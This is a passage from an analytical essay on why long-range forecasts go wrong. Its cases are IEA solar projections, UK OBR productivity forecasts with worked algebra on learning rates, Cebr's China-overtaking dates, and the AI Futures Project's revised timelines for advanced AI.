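The projections of total capacity failed just as badly. In its 2015 outlook, the agency expected the world to have 1,405 GW of solar capacity in 2050, but the world already had 1,610 GW by 2023 (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*). In its 2024 outlook, the agency expected more than 16,000 GW in 2050, about 30 per cent more than it had a year earlier.

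Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, of LUT University in Finland, examined every outlook from 1993 to 2022. They report in pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar power were far too low. Extending a line from the latest figure at a conventional rate would produce that contrast, whereas general carelessness would not. The method comes close for total demand, which changes slowly, but fails for a product whose sales double every few years.

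The most ambitious scenario in the 2022 edition, which reached net-zero emissions by 2050, had solar additions peaking at 657 GW in 2040. The trade association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The IEA's lower count for 2025 was 8 per cent below the projected peak.

Koomey guesses that the agency treated government policy as the main cause of solar growth, which would mean that additions stay flat if policy stays much the same. Koomey sees a contradiction, because if steady policy had produced a decade of rapid growth, more of the same policy should produce more growth. Falling costs were another reason to expect growth. The cost of panels had fallen by 20 to 25 per cent each time cumulative production doubled, so even flat additions would keep making them cheaper. Two more doublings would cut the cost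 by 36 to 44 per cent, and cheaper panels should sell in larger numbers.

The IEA's model may also have contained fixed limits on how much wind and solar power a grid can absorb. Koomey and colleagues had earlier found three levels of such limits in the US government's energy model, which held back wind power even under a high carbon tax. For the IEA's model this is only a suspicion, and it fits the record poorly. A limit on solar power's share of the grid should flatten the line only once solar reaches that share, but the projections went flat almost as soon as they began.

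### Does it help to call them scenarios?

The IEA replies that these paths were never forecasts. Evans and Viisainen quote its 2024 outlook: "none of the scenarios should be viewed as a forecast". Its main scenario follows from existing government policies, and the IEA says it is meant to inform decision-makers rather than predict what they will do. On this reading, a low projection counts as an error only if solar power outgrew it without new government help.

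This defence has some force, because governments did act. The 2015 outlook, for instance, came out before that year's Paris climate agreement, and the agency could hardly have included policies that nobody had adopted yet.

But some of the later revisions had other causes. In its 2020 outlook the agency substantially changed its assumptions about financing costs for wind and solar projects, according to Evans (2021), in *‘Exceptional new normal’*. The following May it raised its forecast of wind and solar growth in China by 45 per cent, because more developers than expected were building without extra subsidies. Those projects are evidence that the agency had misjudged costs, whatever it had assumed about policy.

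The agency also publishes reports on renewable energy that look about five years ahead, which it does call forecasts. In 2020 it forecast that the world would add 1,092 GW of renewable capacity between 2022 and 2026. It raised this to 1,496 GW in 2021 and to about 1,920 GW in 2022 (Gabbatiss, 2022, *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*). The agency attributed the 2022 increase to high fuel prices and the policies that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

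That explains the second increase but not the first, which came before the invasion. The increase in 2021 was 404 GW, almost as large as the 424 GW added in 2022, and larger as a percentage (37 against 28 per cent). The 2020 forecast may have been cautious partly because it dated from the first year of the pandemic. Even so, work that the agency labelled a forecast was missing in the same direction as its scenarios. Calling a path a scenario can excuse a miss that follows a change in policy, but not a decade of flat lines when the agency was also getting costs wrong.

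### The latest revisions are downward

In October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast for renewable capacity added between 2025 and 2030 by 5 per cent, or 248 GW, with solar making up over 70 per cent of the reduction, according to its *Renewable electricity*. The forecast for American solar fell by almost 40 per cent after the government decided to phase out tax credits, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030*. The agency expected the world to add nearly 600 GW of solar capacity in 2025, slightly less in each of the next three years, and close to 700 GW in 2030, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

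The *World Energy Outlook* followed in November 2025. Under policies already in place, solar additions would average 540 GW a year to 2035. They would stall at about the 2024 level, largely because grids would struggle to absorb more, pv magazine reports. A second scenario, which also counts announced policies, had 650 GW a year, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The agency then forecast 3,600 GW of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031 in its *Renewables 2026* report (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That is 600 GW a year, almost exactly the 2025 figure, so the forecast line is flat again, at about six times the height that Koomey described.

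A flat forecast may be right this time. China installed 57 per cent of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 its additions fell almost 55 per cent from a year earlier, after the government replaced fixed electricity prices with auctions, according to GreentechLead's *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (2026). The IEA expects the world's renewable additions to fall by 11 per cent in 2026, after 21 record years in a row. It has also lowered its forecast for China again, but the size of the cut is unclear because GreentechLead gives it as both 13 per cent and 116 GW, which do not fit a six-year total of about 2,520 GW. In the same week, *"Reality keeps surprising the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth* (Hannam, 2026) presented a new book about how the agency has consistently underestimated solar panel output.

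A forecaster who always predicts no growth deserves little credit for being right when growth stops. The IEA deserves some, because in October 2025 it gave China's new auctions as a reason for lowering its forecast. But it expected only a slight dip in solar additions worldwide, and the fall in China has been steep. The agency's critics may also turn out to be wrong. Lopez and colleagues expect additions to reach 1,000 GW a year at some point between 2025 and 2030. Reaching that by 2030 would require additions to grow by more than 10 per cent a year from their 2025 level, and so far they have fallen.

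### Updating a level and updating a slope

Some algebra shows why years of new data did so little for either series. Let A be the latest observed value, b the yearly growth rate that the forecaster assumes, and g the actual growth rate. The forecast for h years ahead is A × (1 + b)^h and the outturn is A × (1 + g)^h. Dividing one by the other gives

forecast ÷ outturn = ((1 + b) ÷ (1 + g))^h

A cancels out, so even with an accurate starting figure, the percentage error at a given distance ahead stays the same in every vintage until the forecaster changes b or g itself changes. The table uses round numbers close to those in the two cases.

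| Years ahead | Traffic (forecast growth 1.85%, actual 0%) | Solar additions (forecast growth 0%, actual 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% too high | 20% too low |
| 5 | 10% too high | 67% too low |
| 10 | 20% too high | 89% too low |

Updating the level still helps, because it stops the errors of earlier editions from piling up. It also makes a new edition look accurate when it comes out, if the data are recent. The traffic report released in 2012 started from 2008 data, which is partly why it was so far off in its first year.

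The meaning of "slope" depends on what the chart shows. On a chart of total solar capacity, the slope is the capacity added each year. The IEA raised its forecast of these additions in edition after edition, but left out their growth from year to year. A forecaster can revise the slope many times and still repeat the error.

Slowness to change an assumed growth rate would explain both records, but optimism would not. Traffic slowed and the forecasts were too high, while solar power sped up and the projections were too low. The states have made both errors with traffic alone. In its 2015 report, the transport department observed that they tended to predict too little traffic when it was growing rapidly and too much when growth slowed. Planners who simply wanted high numbers would not have predicted too little during the boom.

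## Why did British productivity forecasts keep returning to the old trend?

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has produced the British government's official economic forecasts since 2010, could see that productivity growth had fallen after the financial crisis of 2008. But it kept predicting that growth would climb back towards its earlier rate. This was a less obvious version of the mistake American states made when they applied an old rate of traffic growth to each new count.

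Productivity here means output per hour worked. The forecast affects how much the Chancellor, the British finance minister, can spend, because the government's borrowing rules apply to forecasts several years ahead. Thwaites and Christensen estimated in *Trend setters* (2025) that lowering forecast productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points a year would leave a £14 billion shortfall in the public finances by 2029-30.

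One set of estimates puts average productivity growth at 2.2 per cent a year in the decade before the financial crisis and 0.5 per cent in the decade after it. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) gives 2.1 per cent for 1998 to 2007, 0.6 per cent for 2010 to 2019 and 0.4 per cent for 2020 to 2024. *The Anatomy of UK Labour Productivity* (Wales, 2020) reported only 0.2 per cent a year in the ten years after the crisis. All these averages predate a September 2026 revision that considerably raised estimates of growth since the crisis.

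### The reasons the OBR gave

Expecting a recovery was reasonable at first, because productivity growth had rebounded after previous shocks and, as the OBR notes, a lasting change of pace is easier to identify in hindsight. But growth did not rebound this time. In *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, an Oxford submission to Parliament, Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026) plotted every forecast since 2010 against the outturns and found the forecasts persistently well above them.

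The OBR made its largest cut to the long-run assumption in November 2017, because it now gave more weight to the years since the crisis. The cut lowered growth in the final year of its forecast by 0.6 points according to Thwaites and Christensen, or 0.5 points by the OBR's own later account. In March 2020 the OBR took off another 0.1 points, citing continued weakness and Britain's departure from the European Union. By March 2025 the assumption stood at about 1.3 per cent, which the OBR justified as roughly halfway between the averages of the decades before and after the crisis.

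The halfway rule takes the midpoint between the averages of two decades that are already over, so new results do not change it. The good years before the crisis keep half the weight however long ago they were. On the OBR's averages, a forecaster who instead gave equal weight to every year since 1998, leaving out 2008 and 2009, would have got 1.35 per cent at the end of 2019, the same as the halfway rule gives, but 1.16 per cent by the end of 2024.

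In November 2025 the OBR cut its assumption for productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent because it now thought the weakness had lasted too long to be mainly the after-effect of shocks. Trade had grown quickly before the crisis and probably raised productivity, but its share of the economy had stagnated since 2008, and the OBR expected it to fall. Finance, manufacturing and information technology were contributing less than they used to. An ageing population would also draw more workers into health and social care, where productivity is lower. The OBR expected artificial intelligence to add 0.2 points to growth by the end of the forecast, less than computers and the internet had added before 2008.

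New data also mattered. Productivity growth after the pandemic had seemed to be rising towards the assumed rate. But by late 2025 the official figures showed productivity falling by 0.5 per cent a year over the previous two years, and alternative estimates showed growth no stronger than in the 2010s.

Thwaites and Christensen favoured cutting the forecast, but a month before the cut they set out much of the case for leaving it alone. The economy had grown by 1.4 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2025. Official figures implied that output per hour had fallen by 0.5 per cent over that year, but the survey behind them had overstated the rise in employment. When employment was estimated mainly from tax records instead, productivity had risen by 1.6 per cent. Productivity data are also erratic, so a forecaster should rarely revise a long-run trend because of a single year.

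They still wanted a cut because the correction only moved growth from earlier years into the latest one, so total growth since the pandemic was as poor as before. Apart from the pandemic, growth had not averaged more than 1 per cent over any five-year period since 2008. The argument was strong on the data available then, but the September 2026 revision has weakened it.

Even after the cut, the OBR still predicted a recovery, with its new forecast rising from 0.7 per cent in 2026 to 1.0 per cent in 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*).

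The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes a large part of the OBR's recent errors to unexpected shocks, such as the pandemic and the 2022 jump in energy prices. It says that higher energy prices may have weakened productivity but that their effect is hard to separate from others. The OBR's central forecasts assume no shocks, good or bad, although the report calls shocks inevitable and often large. As with Samuelson's bad weather, such forecasts will be too high on average if harmful shocks are larger or more common than helpful ones.

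### An equation that always predicts a recovery

A model can predict a recovery year after year without anyone believing in it. Many economic models contain equilibrium correction, a feature that pulls each forecast back towards a long-run average. Castle and colleagues explain the OBR's errors with a one-equation imitation of its much larger model. Written for yearly growth g, such an equation is

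g_t = μ + ρ × (g_(t−1) − μ) + ε_t

Here μ is the long-run average growth rate, ρ is the share of any gap from that average that survives into the next year, and ε is a random disturbance. If the last observed growth rate is g_T, the forecast for h years later is

μ + ρ^h × (g_T − μ)

Because ρ is less than 1, ρ^h shrinks as h grows, and the forecast approaches μ. This works well if growth is low for a temporary reason, such as a strike.

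The equation fails after a location shift, which is a lasting change in the average. Suppose that average growth has fallen from 2.2 to 0.5 per cent, that the equation still contains 2.2, and that ρ is one half. Starting from growth of 0.5 per cent, the forecasts for the next five years are 1.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.1 per cent. Growth stays near 0.5 per cent, so the forecast error approaches 1.7 points, the full size of the shift. By the fifth year, the predicted level of productivity is 7 per cent too high. A year after the first forecast, the forecaster enters the latest growth figure, which is again about 0.5 per cent, and gets the same five forecasts, each dated a year later.

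Castle and colleagues see this pattern in the OBR's record. *The Missing Link*, a note from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), similarly attributes the errors largely to a "statistical quirk" of expecting growth to return to its average. It adds that most other forecasters were also too optimistic.

Replacing the old average is hard. A forecaster who recalculates it from all past data will lower it only slowly, because the good years stay in the sample. In a large model, the shift can also alter many equations at once, and Castle and colleagues warn that it may take many periods to discover which numbers have changed, and longer to estimate their new values.

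However, the OBR's staff adjust their model's results by judgement, and the three members of its committee take responsibility for the productivity assumption, which they discussed and changed several times. The one-equation model reproduces the shape of the forecasts, but this does not prove that an equation caused them, because the committee could have produced the same shape by deciding that part of the old growth would return.

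### Starting from recent growth instead

The alternative that Castle and colleagues recommend is a robust forecast, meaning one that recovers quickly after a shift. It drops the long-run average and starts from recent growth. In simplified form,

forecast growth in every future year = average growth over the last n years

They smooth over the previous two years, so the old growth rate drops out of the forecast within two years of a shift, even if nobody knows why growth fell.

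To treat both methods fairly, the comparison used only the data available at the date of each OBR forecast. It measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. For forecasts from 2010 to early 2020, the robust method was substantially more accurate beyond about five quarters ahead. Over the longer period to 2025, the two methods were about equally accurate up to ten quarters ahead, and the robust method was increasingly more accurate beyond that. The pandemic probably explains the smaller advantage, because a method based on recent growth projects the temporary swings of a lockdown into the future.

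The drawback of a robust forecast is that it reacts to noise, the random variation in growth from year to year, as readily as to a real shift. Suppose growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and each year is independent of the others. Even a forecaster who knows the true average will typically be off by √(1/5), or 0.45 points, when predicting average growth over the next five years. Estimating the average from only two years of data raises the typical error to √(1/2 + 1/5), or 0.84 points.

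| Basis of the forecast | Typical error if nothing has shifted | Typical error after a fall from 2.2 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old average of 2.2 | 0.45 points | 1.76 points |
| Last year's growth | 1.10 points | 1.10 points |
| Average of last two years | 0.84 points | 0.84 points |
| Average of last five years | 0.63 points | 0.63 points |

The figures in the last column apply once the averages contain only years after the shift. The five-year average is then the most accurate of the four, but it takes five years to contain only those years.

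In this example, the two-year average is more accurate than the old average whenever the shift is larger than 1/√2, or about 0.7 points. The fall in British growth, as measured at the time, was more than twice that. In a stable period, though, a forecaster who used two-year averages would nearly double the typical error.

### How fast should a forecaster learn?

A forecaster can also compromise by moving part of the way towards each new result:

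new estimate = old estimate + K × (observation − old estimate)

K is the learning rate, which statisticians call the Kalman gain. If K is 0, the forecaster never learns, and if it is 1, the latest observation replaces everything learned before.

Suppose K is 0.1 and growth falls from 2.2 to 0.5 per cent. The first low year lowers the estimate only to 2.03 per cent. After n years the estimate is 0.5 + 1.7 × 0.9^n, which is still 1.3 per cent after seven years. A forecaster who started in 2010 would therefore have forecast too much growth every year until the OBR's big cut in 2017, even without a motive to do so or an error in the arithmetic. Farmer and colleagues found the same kind of persistent error in their simulated forecasters.

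The right K depends on how much the underlying trend moves compared with the noise. Suppose that observed growth is the trend plus noise, and that the trend itself takes a random step each year. Once the forecaster has a long history to work from, the most accurate K satisfies

K² ÷ (1 − K) = (typical yearly step in the trend ÷ typical noise)²

A K of 0.1 is right if the trend typically moves about a tenth as much in a year as the noise does. If it moves a little over a third as much, K should be 0.3, and the estimate would fall to 0.6 per cent within seven years. Thwaites and Christensen warn that productivity figures are erratic and often revised, and that noise is a reason for a low K.

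The formula also gives a rough measure of how quickly the OBR learned, if we treat each of the fifteen years from 2010 to 2024 as an observation of 0.5 per cent. With a K of 0.1, the estimate in early 2025 would have been 0.85 per cent. The OBR's estimate was still 1.3 per cent, which corresponds to a K of about 0.05. Its cut to 1.0 per cent raises the implied K to about 0.08.

A K of 0.05 is hard to defend. If the noise is 1 point, it implies a trend that moves by about 0.05 points in a typical year and by only 0.2 points over fifteen years. Someone who believed this would have thought a fall of 1.7 points practically impossible. Slow learning is therefore a good defence of the forecasts made before 2017 but, given the data available at the time, a poor defence of keeping 1.3 per cent until 2025.

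A forecaster who has just watched the banking system nearly collapse has reason to think that the trend has moved more than usual, and should raise K for a few years rather than keep it constant. A long run of errors in the same direction is another reason to raise it. Applying the formula also means making a small revision every year, whereas the OBR left its long-run assumption almost unchanged for eight years after 2017. Thwaites and Christensen suggested that the OBR review the assumption annually and publish its conclusions.

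### The hours were wrong

On 17 September 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published new estimates of how many hours the British work. It had previously relied on the Labour Force Survey, which asks people how many hours they worked. According to *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (Taylor, 2026), this method had increasingly overestimated average hours and so underestimated productivity growth.

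The new method calculates total hours from separate measures of jobs and hours per job. It adjusts for holidays, sickness, overtime and the pandemic furlough scheme, and checks the hours against employers' reports, as the ONS's *Component approach to measuring labour productivity, UK* explains. The biggest reason for the lower hours seems to be that people take more holiday than the old figures showed (Jessop, 2026, *Six questions and answers on the new productivity data*).

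Revised figures show that average weekly hours fell by about 5 per cent between 2007 and 2024, where the old figures had shown a 1 per cent rise. The estimates of total output did not change, so output per hour must have been about 6 per cent higher than previously thought. The Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026) puts productivity growth from 2007 to 2019 at 1.0 per cent a year on the new figures, up from the earlier estimate of 0.5 per cent. That moved Britain from the second-slowest growth in the G7 group of large rich economies to the second-fastest.

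The table shows how much of the forecast error this removes for a forecaster who expected growth to return to 2.2 per cent. The last row uses yearly rates calculated from Jessop's totals for 2008 to 2024, which rose from 8.7 to 15.8 per cent.

| Period | Old figure | New figure | Old miss | Remaining miss | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.7 points | 1.2 points | 29% |
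| 2009–2019 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.5 points | 0.9 points | 40% |
| 2008–2024 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.7 points | 1.3 points | 24% |

The middle row is the fairest to the OBR, which did not exist during the crash of 2008 and 2009. Even in that row, 60 per cent of the miss remains. Van Reenen (2026), in *Budget 2026*, also notes that revised growth since the crisis is still only about half the rate before it.

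By contrast, the 1.3 per cent assumption that the OBR gave up in November 2025 exactly matches the revised average for 2009 to 2019, so it shows no error when measured against that decade. The OBR had used a questionable rule to reach the right figure, and it dropped that figure partly because of faulty data.

"The data are wrong" was therefore a correct explanation for part of the record. It was also more credible than most such explanations, because it came from statisticians who had no forecast to defend and could point to employers' records. Forecasters already knew that the survey had problems, but they had mostly looked for them in its count of workers, and the larger problem turned out to be average hours. The alternative estimates that the OBR cited in 2025, for example, replaced the survey's count of workers but only slightly adjusted its figure for average hours.

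The revision also weakens the case for robust forecasts. Castle and colleagues scored both methods in January 2026 against the old productivity figures. If growth in the 2010s was 1.3 per cent but the data available at the time showed about 0.7 per cent, a forecast based on recent growth would have been about 0.6 points too low, and a forecast of 2.2 per cent would have been 0.9 points too high. The robust forecast is still more accurate, but by much less. A forecaster using the learning formula would have had the same problem, because a steady understatement, unlike random noise, doesn't average out over the years.

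Castle and colleagues note that the OBR also tended to overestimate growth in total output. The revision did not change the output figures, so those errors are as large as before. The same is true of tax revenue.

The new figures came too late to shape the October 2026 forecast. On 8 September, nine days before the ONS published the figures, the OBR completed its economic forecast, to which it had yet to add the Budget's measures (OBR, *Economic and fiscal outlook*, 2026). The October document has a section on the revisions, but in its summary the OBR attributes the changes in its forecast to energy prices and interest rates.

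Jessop argues that the OBR may still have good reason later to leave its forecast of total output unchanged. In November 2025 it expected productivity to grow by 1.0 per cent a year and total hours by 0.5 per cent, so output would grow by 1.5 per cent. Output would still grow by 1.5 per cent if productivity grew by 1.3 per cent and hours by only 0.2 per cent.

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.5 per cent on the new measure, after rising by 4.1 per cent the year before. *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) puts it 8.8 per cent above its 2019 level, an average rise of about 1.2 per cent a year. Two years of fast growth are weak evidence of a new trend, but the recovery the OBR had long predicted may already have been under way when it lowered its forecast in November 2025.

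## When a predicted date moves, is the forecaster learning?

Every new productivity figure tested the OBR's forecasts. A forecast that something will happen by a certain date meets no such test until the date arrives, and a forecaster who moves the date in time never has to face one. But the movement itself can be measured. Date drift is the number of years by which a predicted date moves for each year that passes between forecasts:

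date drift = (new date − old date) ÷ years between the forecasts

In the 19 years between the 1961 and 1980 editions of Samuelson's textbook, the earliest date for the Soviet economy to overtake the American one moved 18 years later, and the latest date moved 15 years later. Dividing each shift by 19 gives its drift, which is 0.95 for the earliest date and 0.79 for the latest. Drift is 0 if the forecaster keeps the same date, 1 if the event stays equally far away, above 1 if the wait gets longer, and below 0 if the date moves earlier.

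The result depends on which editions one compares, and the average over two decades hides two jumps in opposite directions. Samuelson's earliest predicted date became seven years earlier between the 1961 and 1967 editions, a drift of −1.2 years per calendar year. It then became eleven years later between the 1967 and 1970 editions, a drift of 3.7.

For a race between two economies, suppose the forecaster enters the latest output figures in each edition but always assumes the same growth gap. The overtaking formula then gives

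date drift = 1 − (actual growth gap ÷ assumed growth gap)

If the follower gains no ground, the drift is 1. The textbooks that Levy and Peart examined showed no gain, so an unchanged assumption would produce a drift close to 1. If the follower gains ground twice as fast as assumed, the drift is −1.

Suppose progress runs at half the assumed pace. A forecaster who keeps assuming the old pace will move the predicted date half a year later every year, while one who corrects the pace will move it once, by a lot, and then leave it alone. One large revision can therefore be a better sign of learning than a series of small ones.

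### Events that give no warning

A drift of 1 isn't always an error. Suppose an event has a known 5 per cent chance of happening each year, and nothing beforehand shows whether it is close. The median wait m is the time by which the event has a 50 per cent chance of having happened, so (1 − 0.05)^m = 0.5 and m is about 13.5 years. If ten years pass without the event, the yearly chance is still 5 per cent and the median wait is still 13.5 years. The forecaster is therefore right to move the median date ten years later.

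A forecaster who can see this coming has no reason to move the date at once, because the date moves later only if nothing happens. The average wait in this example is 20 years. Over the next year, there is a 95 per cent chance that nothing happens, which moves the expected date one year later, and a 5 per cent chance that the event happens, which moves it 19 years earlier, so the expected change is zero. People who read old forecasts of something that still hasn't happened see only the years when the date moved later.

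Usually the forecaster doesn't know the rate either. Each quiet year is then some evidence that the rate is low, so the wait should actually lengthen. Let the unknown rate be λ events per year, and describe the forecaster's uncertainty about it by a gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive quantities, with shape a and a second parameter b, measured in years. A larger a means more certainty about the rate. After t years without the event, Bayes' rule leaves a unchanged and raises b to b + t. For a given λ, the chance of another s quiet years is e^(−λs). Averaged over the forecaster's uncertainty, this becomes

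((b + t) ÷ (b + t + s))^a

Setting this probability to one half gives a median wait of (b + t) × (2^(1/a) − 1) years. Adding the t years already past gives the median date, which moves later by 2^(1/a) years for every year that passes.

When a is 1, the predicted date should move back two years per year. If b is 10, the forecaster starts with a median wait of ten years, and after ten years without the event the median wait is twenty. When a is 2, the date moves 1.4 years per year. When a is 10, it moves 1.07, almost the same as the one year per year for a known rate.

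By this standard Samuelson moved his dates too little. The defence fails for Soviet output because the gap has to narrow before one economy overtakes another, and that gives warning. For the two dates in the 1961 graph to come true, Soviet output had to reach between 73 and 89 per cent of American output by 1980. In the textbooks it was still about half. After twenty years with no relative gain, a forecaster has direct evidence about the difference in growth rates and doesn't need to infer it from the lack of an overtaking so far.

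### China and the United States

The Centre for Economics and Business Research (Cebr), a London consultancy, publishes a *World Economic League Table* every December. The report includes Cebr's forecast of the year when China's output, measured in dollars, will pass that of the United States.

| Edition | Predicted year | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 2028 | 15 |
| December 2014 | 2025 | 11 |
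| December 2017 | 2030 | 13 |
| December 2019 | 2033 | 14 |
| December 2020 | 2028 | 8 |
| December 2021 | 2030 | 9 |
| December 2022 | 2036 | 14 |
| December 2025 | 2045 | 20 |

The first date comes from McIntyre (2013), *China Will Pass U.S. as No. 1 Economy in 2028*. The 2017 date, 2030, follows from the *World Economic League Table 2020*, where Cebr described its new date of 2033 as three years later than its forecast two years before. Over the twelve years, the predicted date moved by 17 years, an average of about 1.4 years per year.

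Cebr gave reasons for most of the changes. Cebr (2014) brought the date forward because of revisions to China's output figures. In 2020 Cebr brought it forward again because China had weathered the pandemic better than the West (Burden, 2020). Two years later, Cebr's *World Economic League Table 2023* (2022) attributed a six-year delay to China's zero-Covid policy and trade tensions. The 2026 edition's date of 2045 is earlier than the previous year's, mainly because Cebr had become more pessimistic about the United States.

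The predicted date moves partly because the comparison is in dollars, so a fall in the Chinese currency immediately reduces the measured size of China's economy. With a growth gap of 3 percentage points a year, a 10 per cent fall delays the overtaking by about three and a half years, even if neither country's real growth changes.

Cebr's revisions during the pandemic are harder to justify. China's handling of the pandemic led Cebr to bring the date forward five years in 2020, and was part of the reason it pushed the date back in 2022. Each change had grounds at the time, but if China's economy grows 3 percentage points a year faster than America's, bringing the date forward five years takes a 16 per cent rise in the ratio of Chinese to American output. That is a lot to expect from one bad year, unless the damage to the West was going to last. Cebr seems to have reacted too strongly to the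 latest news, moving a long-range forecast by five or six years, whereas the OBR learned too slowly from each new result.

Cebr held more firmly to its forecast that China would overtake the United States than to the date. In July 2023, five months before the next edition came out, Cebr's *We forecast that China will be the world’s largest economy* (2023) said that edition would "almost certainly still expect" China to do so. But the same article predicted that the United States would regain the lead in 2057, and the 2022 edition warned that sanctions after an attack on Taiwan might prevent China from overtaking at all, an outcome that Samuelson's graph did not allow for.

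Cebr also did more than restart an old trend line. With the same growth gap, the wait could have lengthened from 15 years to 20 only if China had fallen further behind. The reasons Cebr gave in 2022 and 2025 concern future growth in the two countries, which is the part of the model that Samuelson did not change.

### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

Forecasters long had a reputation for predicting that human-level artificial intelligence was always the same number of years away. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions made over several decades. The most common forecast was that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts. For the field as a whole, that is a drift of about 1, meaning the predicted date moved about one year later for each year that passed, though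 different people made the predictions.

Individual forecasters have since published dated records of their predictions. The fullest are from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The table gives their median dates for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, except for the last row, which applies the shift of about a year and a half announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

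| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland revised his date five times between 2021 and April 2025, including a move to 2035 in mid-2024, and each time he moved it earlier. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction only one time in sixteen. Uneventful years should, if anything, move a date later, so he was probably learning too slowly. Kokotajlo kept his date at 2027 for two years, then moved it later by about three and a half years during 2025.

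Newspapers reported that change as a retreat from a prediction of 2027. According to the AI Futures Project, several of them had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, so this comparison can make the forecast seem to have moved much more than it did. Measuring the change requires comparing the same statistic for the same milestone in both forecasts.

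The reasons for the later dates are unusually well documented. With middling values for every input, the April 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder, an AI that outdoes the best human programmers, in January 2027. The new model in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted one in December 2031. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before that point. This change partly corrected a bug and partly corrected an unnoticed assumption that software research does not get harder as it advances. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added a year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments use added another. Changes to other inputs added the last year, including 0.6 years because measured progress had been slower than expected.

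The date moved because they had changed the model. They also wrote down what would change their minds again. Kokotajlo said he would shorten his forecast if benchmark trends kept up their pace, but he thought a slowdown was more likely than not. He expected progress to fall back towards its long-run average because companies could not keep expanding one kind of training so quickly. He was relying on the same sort of trend line as the OBR, and his failed within months.

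The project responded quickly. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is the length of the software tasks (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, because measurements of new models had continued the fast recent trend. Kokotajlo also changed the target as well as the pace, cutting the time horizon he thought necessary to automate coding from three years to one. He had weaker evidence for this change, which he made because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

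In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) also compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Someone who accepted this finding but still expected the original pace from then on would have had a drift of 0.35. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead worked out when events would arrive if the slower pace continued. By August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's.

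In the same update, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three methods of predicting automated coding gave similar dates. One was based on time horizons, another on revenue and the third on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. But the authors had chosen many of the inputs by judgement, and they admitted they might have unknowingly leaned towards their existing views.

They were surprised again less than three months later. METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of this below 4 per cent. Kokotajlo had put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, meaning that a company would rather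 rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the authors now expect this in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

To get a new date, Lifland and colleagues kept the old model and discarded the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining futures had a median date of February 2027. This procedure is right if the model is sound and one of its unlikely futures has come true. But the model gave this outcome less than a 4 per cent chance, which is also a reason to doubt the model, including its unlikely futures. They looked for what was wrong with it and reached no firm conclusion. They named their evidence for moving the date, but moved it before they had repaired the model. Their simpler extrapolations, which mostly don't use the model, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

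In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are updating too quickly. METR's evidence is about the automation of AI research. Sceptics have usually argued that the obstacle comes later, for example in collecting data from other fields, and anyone who held that view has learned nothing new about that obstacle. This is a good argument against moving the date for AI that beats experts at everything, which Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. It is a much weaker argument against moving their date for an automated researcher.

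### Forecasts that AI progress overtook

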